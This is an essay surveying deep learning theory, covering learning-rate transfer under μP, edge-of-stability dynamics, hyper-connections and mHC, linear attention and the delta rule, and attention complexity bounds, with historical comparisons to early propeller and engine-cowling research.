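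Lowering one learning rate for the whole network would not have the same effect. Yang and colleagues measured how much different parts of a transformer changed in the first few steps of ordinary training. The output scores and attention scores changed more in wider networks, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. A rate low enough for the scores would therefore leave the embeddings almost untrained. Under μP, width did not affect the size of any of the three changes, as the theory predicts.

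Researchers still have to find the best learning rate by tuning, but the rules let them do so on a small network and copy the settings to a large one. In ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best rate changed about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the rate that was best at width 128 was still best at 8,192.

In a translation experiment, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of tuning a network with the same amount of compute. They could either try five settings on the full network, or try 64 on a network a quarter as wide and transfer the best to the full one. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transferred settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. The main benefit of transfer was reliability, since a quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for the transferred settings. When the researchers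 copied settings from the small network without μP, training diverged.

They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, by searching for good settings on a network with 13 million weights and using them in the larger model. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With these settings, BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for settings that other researchers had tuned carefully.

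The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million weights, using 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. With the settings they found, the large model reached a loss of 1.98, while a rerun with GPT-3's original settings reached 2.03. This gap is weak evidence for μP because the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, used less precise arithmetic, and was not retuned. The test does show that tuning a small model can find good settings for a model that would take too much compute to tune directly.

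Some settings, such as dropout (randomly switching off units) and weight decay, don't transfer, because the right amount depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) lists later work that tests μP on models with up to 10 billion weights and extends it to other architectures and optimizers. Qiu and colleagues used rules of this kind when they found that Muon kept its advantage in larger models.

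### Why transfer works at real widths

Yang and colleagues themselves pointed out a gap in the explanation. If a network of width 256 already behaved like an infinitely wide one, a wider network would have no lower loss, and nobody would need to train it. If it doesn't, the theory doesn't explain why the two should share a best learning rate. Transfer is useful only because the best learning rate stabilizes as width grows while the loss is still improving, which the infinite-width calculation does not predict.

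Theorists have since closed part of the gap. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that under μP the best learning rate approaches a fixed, non-zero value as width grows, while under the usual rules it approaches zero. The proof covers only networks without nonlinear functions. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few large-scale properties of a network settle quickly as it gets wider and largely determine the best settings. Although the rule is correct over a wide range, they accept that the theory does not fully explain how well transfer works, partly because the width of real networks is much smaller than the number of examples they train on.

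In a residual network, a designer can multiply each block's output by a factor that shrinks as the network gets deeper. Theorists have worked out the limit of infinite depth for two such factors. The running total of the blocks' outputs behaves like a random walk from block to block when the factor is 1/√depth, and changes smoothly when it is 1/depth. Both limits are mathematically sound, so researchers had to compare them by experiment.

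In *Don't be lazy*, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained transformers under both rules and called the 1/depth version CompleteP. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Rule | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| μP alone | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| μP with 1/√depth | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| μP with 1/depth | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Compared with μP alone, the 1/depth rule saved 11.8 percent of the compute in the first network, whose shape was the best for its budget, and 34.4 percent in the very deep one. The 1/√depth rule increased the compute by about a fifth or more. The savings support claim (c), since a derived rule reduced the compute needed for training. But theorists had derived both rules, and choosing the wrong one would have been worse than using neither. De and Smith had good results in image networks with multipliers that started at 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues think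 it is still unclear which of the two limits matters more.

### The edge of stability

Theorists derived μP and then tested it. In another case, researchers observed something that theory had not predicted, and the explanation came afterwards.

The one-weight network with loss (2w − 6)² illustrates the theory they started from. The curvature of this loss, its second derivative, is 8. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the right weight by 1 − 8η. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature to be less than 2/η. Training diverged at a learning rate of 0.3 because the factor was −1.4. A larger network has different curvatures in different directions, and its sharpness is the largest of them. On this theory, training should be stable while the sharpness is below 2/η and break down above it.

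In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks on the full dataset at every step. It rose steadily until it reached 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Training then became unstable but did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold, and the loss fluctuated but still fell over longer periods. When they lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose again and stopped at the new, higher threshold.

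Damian and colleagues worked out a general mechanism in 2022. In a simplified version, the loss is ½s(y)x², where x is the position in the steepest direction and the curvature s depends on the position y in another direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20. If s is 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x swings back and forth more and more widely. But the gradient for y is ½s′(y)x², so wider swings push y harder toward values where the curvature is lower. Once s falls to 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, and the swings die down. In a real network, the curvature then rises again, and the cycle repeats.

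In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved that, from a large region of starting points, gradient descent ends with a sharpness very close to 2/η. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and colleagues averaged out the oscillations. The averaged weights follow a smooth path, as if the loss included a penalty for curvature. The researchers used this path to predict accurately how the weights of real networks would move under several optimizers over long stretches of training.

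This is a good explanation by the standard of changed conditions, because it predicts what happens at a new learning rate and identifies the mechanism, but it is still partial. Theorists have proved that the sharpness rises in networks without nonlinear functions, but nobody has a quantitative account of the rise in realistic networks. Computing the averaged path takes so much computing power that researchers can follow it only for small networks on small datasets, and it becomes less accurate at high learning rates. It may also fail for networks that use ReLU. The measurements come from training on the whole dataset at once, whereas developers of large models use batches.

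### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see these results as the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to describe how training unfolds, as mechanics describes how bodies move. It would track overall quantities such as loss and sharpness and predict what typically happens, whereas the older bounds covered the worst case.

They describe five kinds of evidence. Infinite limits, simple measured laws and rules for hyperparameters make up three of them. Another is a collection of simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. In the smallest, two equal weights w multiply to give a = w², and training has to raise a from nearly zero to a target s. With a very small learning rate, a grows according to

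da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When gradient descent trains two equal weights whose product starts at 0.001, the product gets halfway to a target of 4 at time 1.0 and halfway to a target of 1 at time 3.5. Networks that behave this way therefore learn the larger components of a task first. Saxe and colleagues derived this behaviour in 2014 for deep networks without nonlinear functions, under simplifying assumptions about the data. Researchers have since observed something similar in ordinary networks, which often learn simple functions before complex ones.

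The last kind of evidence is that very different networks end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. Networks trained on different tasks, or even one trained on images and another on text, develop similar internal features as they improve. If many systems behave alike, the cause is probably something simple that they share. But the similarity of features depends heavily on how researchers measure it, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

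They also state an assumption behind much of this work, which they call the discretization hypothesis. It holds that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Making the network larger should then reduce the error. Someone could refute the hypothesis by showing that finite size gives networks a general benefit that they can't get in any other way.

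Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning. Sceptics point out that capable people have looked for a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting systems are recent, experiments on them are fast, and the major sciences also took decades. These are reasons for patience, but they would apply equally to a search that was going to fail.

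Another objection is that theorists study objects far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of one small part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. μP supports their answer, since it scales a transformer's learning rate without explaining anything the transformer has learned. Other critics think the explanation lies in the data, and Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning.

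Some sceptics expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts will stay involved, and that overseeing AI will require a theory people can read. Their claim about experts is the less secure of the two, because it depends on how quickly AI systems improve at research.

LawrenceC reviewed the paper and thought it made a better case that some theory exists than that the theory is broad or useful. In LawrenceC's view, theorists had mostly rederived what experimenters already knew. The notable exception was μP, though a toy calculation could produce much of it. Learning mechanics also doesn't try to explain the particular algorithm that any one network has learned.

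A one-paragraph toy calculation is enough to justify dividing the learning rate by the width, without any theorem about infinite networks. The full theory also shows that every choice of scaling that neither explodes nor does nothing leads to either lazy or rich behaviour, so designers can be confident that they have not overlooked a third kind.

A few days later, LawrenceC partly withdrew the criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had remembered μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but further reading showed that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain. That work tracked how signals pass through wide networks before training starts, and it already contained special cases of Yang's theorems. LawrenceC now credits the field with at least one tradition that has made cumulative progress and predictions that were confirmed.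 LawrenceC still thinks that nobody has answered the largest questions, including why training generalizes, why particular architectural choices work and which features a network will learn, and that the work on infinite width doesn't address the puzzle of random labels.

### Phenomena that seldom occur in practice

A theory can also explain something that hardly matters. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that this is true of theories about three popular subjects. Among the papers accepted in 2024, 149 at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR, another large conference, mentioned at least one of these subjects.

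In double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets more weights. Ordinary regularization usually removes this effect, which generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. In grokking, a network gets every training example right early on but starts to do well on new examples only much later. Researchers have found it mainly in small artificial tasks such as arithmetic, or after greatly enlarging the starting weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could do equally well if trained alone. The evidence for it is good, but the standard way to find the small network is to train the large one first, which saves no computation. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis with Michael Carbin, has said he no longer thinks people should work on it.

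Jeffares and van der Schaar use a parody to show the danger of explaining results after the fact. They rounded the weights of networks that showed double descent and grokking, two famous puzzles, and found that the number of primes among the weights tracked test performance in both cases. This "explanation" fits the data it was made to fit, but it is useless because it gives no reason to expect anything about other networks.

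They also point out that anyone with a network's weights and data can calculate each activation and update exactly. This predicts everything that will happen in that network but teaches no general principle. So an explanation has to do more than predict. It also has to be simpler than what it explains and apply to more than one case.

Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these subjects, and recommend using odd cases to test broad theories. Double descent, for example, made theorists reconsider the idea that larger models must eventually overfit. Work on grokking also drew attention to a numerical fault in the standard softmax function and led to a more stable version. They answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which research will be useful by arguing that an uncertain estimate is still better than a random one.

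That answer is reasonable, but the history of infinite-width theory suggests applying it with caution. The lazy regime also described practical networks poorly, so someone who screened projects for direct relevance might have rejected it. Yet theorists learned which scaling lets a network learn features by comparing the lazy regime with the rich regime, and the rule for learning rates came from that comparison.

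## Mathematical analysis of architectures

The μP rules set learning rates for an architecture already chosen. Claim (c), that analysis would give better or cheaper designs, also covers the choice of architecture. Before anyone trains an architecture, equations can sometimes show what it is able to do.

### Keeping a direct path

If each layer of a 100-layer network multiplies the signal by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal (0.9¹⁰⁰) is left at the end. With a gain of 1.1 per layer, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way as they travel back through the network, so the early layers either learn almost nothing or receive updates so large that they ruin the layers' weights.

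Residual connections, which carry the running total from layer to layer, avoid this repeated multiplication:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the total that enters layer l, and F is the function the layer computes. After any number of layers, the total is the original input x₀ plus all the layers' outputs, so x₀ keeps a coefficient of exactly 1. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced this design in 2015 and published much of the analysis the next year, after a residual network had won the ImageNet contest.

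At ByteDance, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single total with several parallel ones, called streams:

Xₗ₊₁ = HₗXₗ + bₗF(aₗXₗ)

X contains the streams, typically four. The weights a combine the streams into one input for the layer, b divides the layer's output among them, and the matrix H mixes them. The network learns a, b and H. Language models trained with hyper-connections did significantly better than models with ordinary residual connections. In a later ablation by DeepSeek, the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss.

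The same matrix weakens the direct path. The original input is now multiplied by every H along the way, and nothing keeps that product close to 1. If the rows of each H sum to 1.1, a signal can grow 3,000-fold in 84 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports measured gains of nearly 3,000 in a 27-billion-weight DeepSeek model with hyper-connections. The model's loss jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 training steps.

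DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only mixing matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns all sum to 1. With two streams, for example, the rows could be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Streams with values of 8 and 2 then become 7.4 and 2.6, which still add up to 10. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so these properties hold at any depth. To obtain such matrices, the program makes all the entries positive, then rescales the rows and columns in turn, 20 times. This leaves small errors that build up from layer to layer, but the largest gain across the network was about 1.6.

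| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |

With four streams, mHC lengthened training by 6.7 percent and ended with a loss 0.021 below the ordinary network's. Most of the improvement in scores came from the hyper-connections themselves. The constraint mainly made training stable, which matters more as models get larger. DeepSeek adopted it for the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

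The constraint preserves the average of the streams but not the differences between them. In the example, the gap between the two streams shrinks from 6 to 4.8 in one layer and would be about 0.07 after 20 such layers. Nearly equal streams hold little more information than a single stream. A network can avoid this by learning to mix the streams less, and Xie and colleagues regard the mixing as an advantage. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) treats the constraint as a limit on what the network can express and proposes a different one. *mHC-lite* (2026) keeps the constraint but satisfies it exactly. DeepSeek published no comparison with other ways of limiting the gain, so its choice may not be the best.

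Mathematical analysis of both residual connections and hyper-connections came after the designs already worked, a pattern that sceptics of theory often point out. But claim (c) doesn't require the analysis to come first. DeepSeek used analysis to find which part of hyper-connections would fail in a deep network and to work out a condition that would prevent the failure.

### A memory of fixed size

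Attention keeps two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For each new token, it compares a third list, that token's query, with all the earlier keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 5 billion comparisons per attention head, and doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

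Linear attention replaces the growing lists with a matrix S whose size never changes:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  output = Sₜqₜ

The network adds each pair of key k and value v to the matrix and reads from the matrix by multiplying it by the query q. The amount of computation per token no longer depends on the length of the text.

Suppose that keys have two dimensions and values are single numbers. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) gives S = (5, 3), and reading with either key returns the right value. If the network then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), S becomes (11, 11) and all three readings are wrong. Perpendicular keys do not interfere with each other, but d dimensions allow only d perpendicular keys, so the network can store at most d pairs without interference.

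The delta rule reduces the damage by treating each new pair as a small least-squares problem. The aim is to change S so that reading with kₜ returns something closer to vₜ. The error is ½‖Skₜ − vₜ‖², and its gradient with respect to S is (Skₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ. One step of gradient descent with step size β then gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The network subtracts what the memory already returns for a key from the new value and stores only the difference. In the example, the memory returns 5.4 for the third key before anything is stored under it, so with β = 1 the rule adds only the 4.6 needed to reach 10.

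| Key | Right value | Reading with plain addition | Reading with the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 11 | 7.76 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 11 | 6.68 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 15.4 | 10 |

S now returns the right value for the newest pair and has smaller errors on the older ones. No rule could remove all the errors, because no choice of two numbers for S returns all three values. The delta rule works perfectly when a text only updates the value under an old key. If the value under (1, 0) changes from 5 to 7 before the third pair arrives, plain addition returns 12, while the delta rule returns 7 and leaves the other pair unchanged.

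*Zoology* (2023), by Simran Arora and colleagues, tests this kind of lookup, known as associative recall. A model sees pairs of items in a text and has to produce the second item when the first appears again. Models without attention are weaker at this, which Arora and colleagues attributed to mixing information between tokens in a way that depends too little on what the tokens are. Their later Just Read Twice tests consist of questions about a passage. In one version the model gets the whole prompt twice, so a model with a fixed memory can use the first reading to identify what to look for in the second.

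*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the delta rule solves the problem. The study covers 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Of these, 48 had memories of fixed size. Allen-Zhu gave the competing designs memories of equal size and the same training data, and tuned the learning rate of each. Gated linear attention lets old contents fade and adds new pairs to what remains. Gated DeltaNet also lets old contents fade, but uses the delta rule to store new pairs.

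Gated DeltaNet's average score on 13 standard benchmarks was up to 1.1 points higher than the other design's. Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers to both designs. A Canon layer takes a weighted sum of the activations of a token and the three before it, and adds the result to that token's activations. With these layers, the two designs differed by at most 0.3 points at every size. Much of the delta rule's advantage on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which has little to do with the least-squares argument.

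Allen-Zhu also tested recall directly by scattering five sentences, each giving a person's year of birth, through unrelated Wikipedia text and asking the model for the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99 percent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with Canon layers when there were 2,000 tokens of extra text.

| Design | 1.3 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
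|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 48.3 | 71.4 | 66.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 47.9 | 54.9 | 68.2 |

The delta rule made no consistent difference. Transformers with 8 billion weights scored above 97 percent on the same test.

A shortage of memory is an unlikely cause, because each block's memory in the largest models contains about a million numbers and the question concerns only five names and five years. But the network also has to process the unrelated text, and with 128 dimensions per head, the keys of 2,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular. The network must therefore learn to store most tokens weakly or not at all, before the question appears. A transformer doesn't have to learn this because it keeps every token. The algebra correctly describes the risk of interference, but it doesn't predict how well a network will learn to avoid it in training. Allen-Zhu likewise argues that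 whether a network can learn a solution matters far more than whether one exists.

Developers have responded with hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next alternates attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, while Falcon-H1 runs attention in parallel with Mamba2, another design with a fixed memory. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as a hybrid of linear attention and attention to selected tokens. The usual explanation is that attention provides quality and the linear layers save computation. Allen-Zhu suggests instead that linear layers handle stored knowledge and very short contexts, while attention handles recall beyond a few hundred tokens. Allen-Zhu has proposed a direct test of this but has not yet run it.

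### Whether attention has to be slow

Linear attention is fast because it computes something different from ordinary attention. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute ordinary attention in much less than quadratic time unless the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving at most k true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. Under the hypothesis, as k grows, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying every combination of values.

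In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis with much faster algorithms. The proofs about attention are still correct, but because they assume the hypothesis, they no longer show that attention is slow. They don't show that it can be fast either. Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

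A narrower assumption, about the orthogonal vectors problem, can replace the old hypothesis. Given two lists of n vectors made of zeros and ones, the task is to decide whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second have no position where both contain a 1. The obvious method compares all n² pairs, much as attention compares every query with every key. The assumption is that no algorithm does substantially better. The old hypothesis implied this, but a fast algorithm for k-SAT doesn't automatically give one for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody knows how to get one from the new results, and that the assumption is still an open conjecture.

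Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, explain that this conjecture, if true, is enough to imply that accurate attention needs nearly quadratic time in the worst case whenever the dimension of the keys grows with the length of the text, however slowly. The barrier therefore still stands, but with less support than before, because a faster algorithm would refute the conjecture but no longer a famous hypothesis about k-SAT as well. Chukhin proved that the orthogonal vectors problem needs close to n² operations on circuits with a fixed number of layers, but ordinary computers are not restricted in this way. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, uses a new hypothesis to restore similar barriers for comparing strings of symbols, but does not deal with attention.

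If the dimension d of the keys is fixed, attention can be computed in less than quadratic time. The method in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* takes time that grows roughly as n^(2−1/d) for n tokens, and Huang and Chen reduced the exponent to 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1). With 64 dimensions, this lowers the exponent from 1.984 to 1.939. At a million tokens, n^1.939 is only 2.3 times smaller than n², and factors that depend on the dimension, which this comparison omits, would probably outweigh the reduction. These results are mathematically interesting, but they don't yet give engineers a more efficient design.

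Many developers reduce computation by applying attention to only some of the tokens. DeepSeek's sparse attention, for instance, uses a lightweight scoring step to pick 2,048 tokens out of a context of up to 128,000. Ding proved that this can make a network fail at a task that requires calculating an address from information spread across the whole input, then looking up the entry at that address. Finding a bug in a large program can have the same structure, because a programmer first has to trace calls through many files to learn which function to read. Two layers of full attention can do Ding's task perfectly, but a sparse network that selects too few tokens for its number of layers does barely better than a coin toss, even if every token could in principle influence the output.

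Ding suggests that this could help explain why models with openly available weights, most of which adopted sparse attention, went from about three months behind the best closed models to about six. The theorem gives this idea little support, because for three layers and 128,000 tokens it applies only to networks that select fewer than roughly 360 tokens. Ding also shows how a sparse network that selects 2,048 tokens can do the task in three layers, even with about 4 million entries, and real models have dozens of layers. Differences in compute and training data could also explain the gap, and Ding agrees that they contribute.

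### Layers and written steps

Full attention also has limits. Suppose a prompt lists every employee's manager and asks for the manager of the manager of Ann's manager. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so a network that answers immediately must do them in successive layers. In work that Ding summarises, Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with L layers can't chain L such lookups unless its width grows as a power of the input's length.

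They also proved that written reasoning steps help. Once the model has written down the name of Ann's manager, the next question is a single lookup, and the model can use all its layers again to answer it. The number of lookups can then grow with the length of the answer instead of being limited by the number of layers. This is a good explanation of why models benefit from writing out their reasoning. The theorem doesn't give the number of lookups at which a particular model will fail, because it describes what happens as inputs become very long.

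In practice, models can fail long before they reach this limit. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Answering takes two lookups, and guessing among the three years is right 33 percent of the time. The models had 24 to 32 layers, yet almost all scored close to chance. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

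The models had to answer without writing out steps and had been trained only to predict text, so the result doesn't apply to finished assistants. It does show that a model can learn much less than its architecture can represent. Much smaller transformers, with no more than 12 layers, learned longer chains of lookups when Allen-Zhu trained them on suitable examples. The likely problem is that ordinary text contains too few such examples, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding some early in training.

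### Synthetic tests of single skills

The small transformers come from an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, in which Allen-Zhu (2025) compared architectures on five artificial tasks, each meant to isolate one skill. The networks had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
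| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in the right order |
| Capo | Memorise facts from invented biographies |
| Mano | Work out arithmetic expressions from memorised tables |
| Lano | Learn the nested structure of an artificial language |

Ordinary text mixes many skills, which makes small-scale comparisons of architectures unreliable. When Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies, random choices such as the starting weights could change benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, more than most differences between architectures. With artificial tasks, a researcher can produce as many examples of a skill as a network needs to learn it, so differences between architectures appear in networks with fewer than 100 million weights. One such run takes at most 128 processor hours, while a full run with 8 billion weights takes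 about 40,000.

In these tests, designs with a fixed memory stored about 40 percent more knowledge per weight than transformers, while transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. The tests also led to Canon layers and suggested that gated linear attention would match Gated DeltaNet once both had these layers.

The larger study confirmed both suggestions. With Canon layers, transformers with 8 billion weights needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score, although the layers add less than 0.2 percent to the number of weights. At every size, even the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. The transformers with Canon layers also used information about word order differently, so the gain comes from the two changes together.

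One prediction from the small tests, that Canon layers never do harm, failed for a Mamba2 model with 1.3 billion weights. The layers lowered the model's MMLU score by 2 to 3 points, though its overall benchmark average stayed the same.

This is strong evidence for the value of the controlled experiments Rahimi and Recht wanted, but weaker evidence for claim (c), because nobody derived Canon layers from equations. Other designs already contained similar short-range mixing, and even fixed random weights worked well. Synthetic tests also depend on the researcher's judgement about which skills matter, and they measure how readily a network learns a skill from plentiful examples, while ordinary text may offer very few. Experiments on ordinary text have not yet confirmed the prediction that transformers learn chains of lookups faster than fixed-memory designs, because even at 8 billion weights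 nearly every model scored close to chance.

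## Where working designs have come from

Canon layers came out of experiments, and most of the analysis of residual connections followed their success. LeCun considers this order normal. In his reply to Rahimi he wrote that "the engineering artifacts have almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". His examples were the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science.

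The steam engine supports his argument well. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. But some of the progress in between came from careful measurement. James Watt thought of the separate condenser in 1765, after measuring how much steam a model engine wasted in reheating its cylinder. The telescope supports his argument less well. It appeared in 1608, but Johannes Kepler had explained in 1604 how a lens forms an image in the eye, and in 1611 he used his theory to design a new type of telescope.

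The aeroplane is a mixed case, because the first inventors to succeed did so before the complete theory existed, but they had partial theories and good measurements. Nineteenth-century theorists had analysed ships' propellers, but the Wright brothers could not work out from those idealized equations how to shape a blade for air. *1903 Wright Propellers* describes the wind-tunnel experiments that the brothers ran in early 1903, before they designed their propellers. The brothers concluded that a propeller is a wing that moves in a circle. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti contrasts them with French builders of the time, who did little analysis and could learn which designs worked only by flying them.

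### Forty-eight propellers

Vincenti's best-known case study is of propeller tests by William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford University. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), they tested 125 propellers between 1916 and 1926 under a $4,000 contract with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor. They used parameter variation, which is repeatedly measuring a device's performance while systematically changing its dimensions or operating conditions.

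The first tests covered every combination of five properties. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood.

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Pitch divided by diameter | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, varying |
| Average blade width divided by radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | nearly straight, curved |
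| Driving face | flat, cambered |

Durand and Lesley tested a grid of 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers, each three feet across and shaped by hand from sugar pine. They measured thrust and torque at a range of speeds. Such a grid can show that the best blade width depends on the pitch, just as the best learning rate can depend on a network's depth.

The results were of little use to a designer without a way to apply them to full-size propellers. Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, listed some fifteen variables that might affect performance, including the air's viscosity and the stiffness of the blades. He then used dimensional analysis, which relies only on the fact that both sides of an equation must have the same units, and arrived at

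T = ρD²V² φ(V/(ND))

Here T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air, D the diameter, V the air speed and N the number of turns per second. The ratio V/(ND) is how many diameters the propeller moves forward in one turn. Model tests supplied the function φ, so nobody had to derive it. A nine-foot propeller at 120 mph has the same V/(ND) as a three-foot model of the same shape turning at the same rate in a 40 mph wind, so its thrust should be 9 × 9 = 81 times the model's.

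Durand knew that the equation left out some effects. A model a third the size of the real propeller needs three times the air speed to reproduce the effects of viscosity, but the same air speed to reproduce the effects of compressing the air. He showed that only a full-size model can meet all such conditions. He therefore ignored viscosity, compression and the bending of the blades, and wrote that only experience could justify doing so. Four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, gave nearly the same results, but they covered a narrow range of sizes.

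In a stricter test in 1924, reported in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (1926), Durand and Lesley compared five full-size propellers, about eight feet across, with models of the same shapes. The efficiencies agreed closely, but thrust and power were 6 to 10 percent higher in flight. Efficiency is the ratio of useful power to the power absorbed, so errors of similar size in both largely cancel. Part of the discrepancy may have come from the measurements, since Durand and Lesley inferred power from the engine's calibration and the engine lost about 3.5 percent of its power during the tests.

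Aircraft engineers used the catalogue for years, and it also gave theorists results to explain. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, a later NACA report, used the data to look for the mechanism of propeller action. It found that under flight conditions, the speed of the air behind a propeller rises linearly with blade-tip speed when both are divided by flight speed.

In deep learning, μP does a similar job to Durand's ratio. Its rule for hidden layers keeps the learning rate times the width constant, so that a small network can stand in for a large one. Kaplan and colleagues gave networks of every size the same length of warmup, which failed to hold the right ratio constant and distorted their scaling law. Large sweeps can therefore produce sound design data without a full theory, but only if researchers know what to keep constant as size changes. Durand could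 list the relevant physical quantities and their units, but nobody has a comparable list for text.

### Covering the engine

Fred Weick, an engineer at NACA, learned the method from the Stanford tests and applied it to engine covers. Designers of the 1920s left the cylinders of air-cooled engines exposed to the wind, which cooled them but caused a lot of drag. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* describes how Weick's team tested ten designs, from a bare engine to one completely enclosed.

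The enclosed engine overheated at first. After the team changed the openings and added baffles to direct the air, it cooled about as well as the bare engine, and the cover reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one. The cover raised a Curtiss Hawk's top speed from 118 to 137 mph. Designers had thought that a completely enclosed engine could not be air-cooled. Weick discovered that it could by testing well beyond the range that interested them, which is a strong argument for wide sweeps.

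The same programme later ran into the limits of parameter variation, which Hansen sums up as "seeking effects now and saving causes for later". A cover that worked on one aeroplane could do much worse on another, because the result depended on the shape of the body behind it. A new round of experiments stalled between 1931 and 1934. NACA's engineers then turned to a more analytical approach, and by the start of the Second World War they largely understood how the covers worked.

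Theory and testing became more closely linked as aeronautics matured. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti recalls directing wind-tunnel studies of wings at supersonic speeds from 1946 to 1948. He says engineers use theory very differently from scientists who want to understand the physical world.

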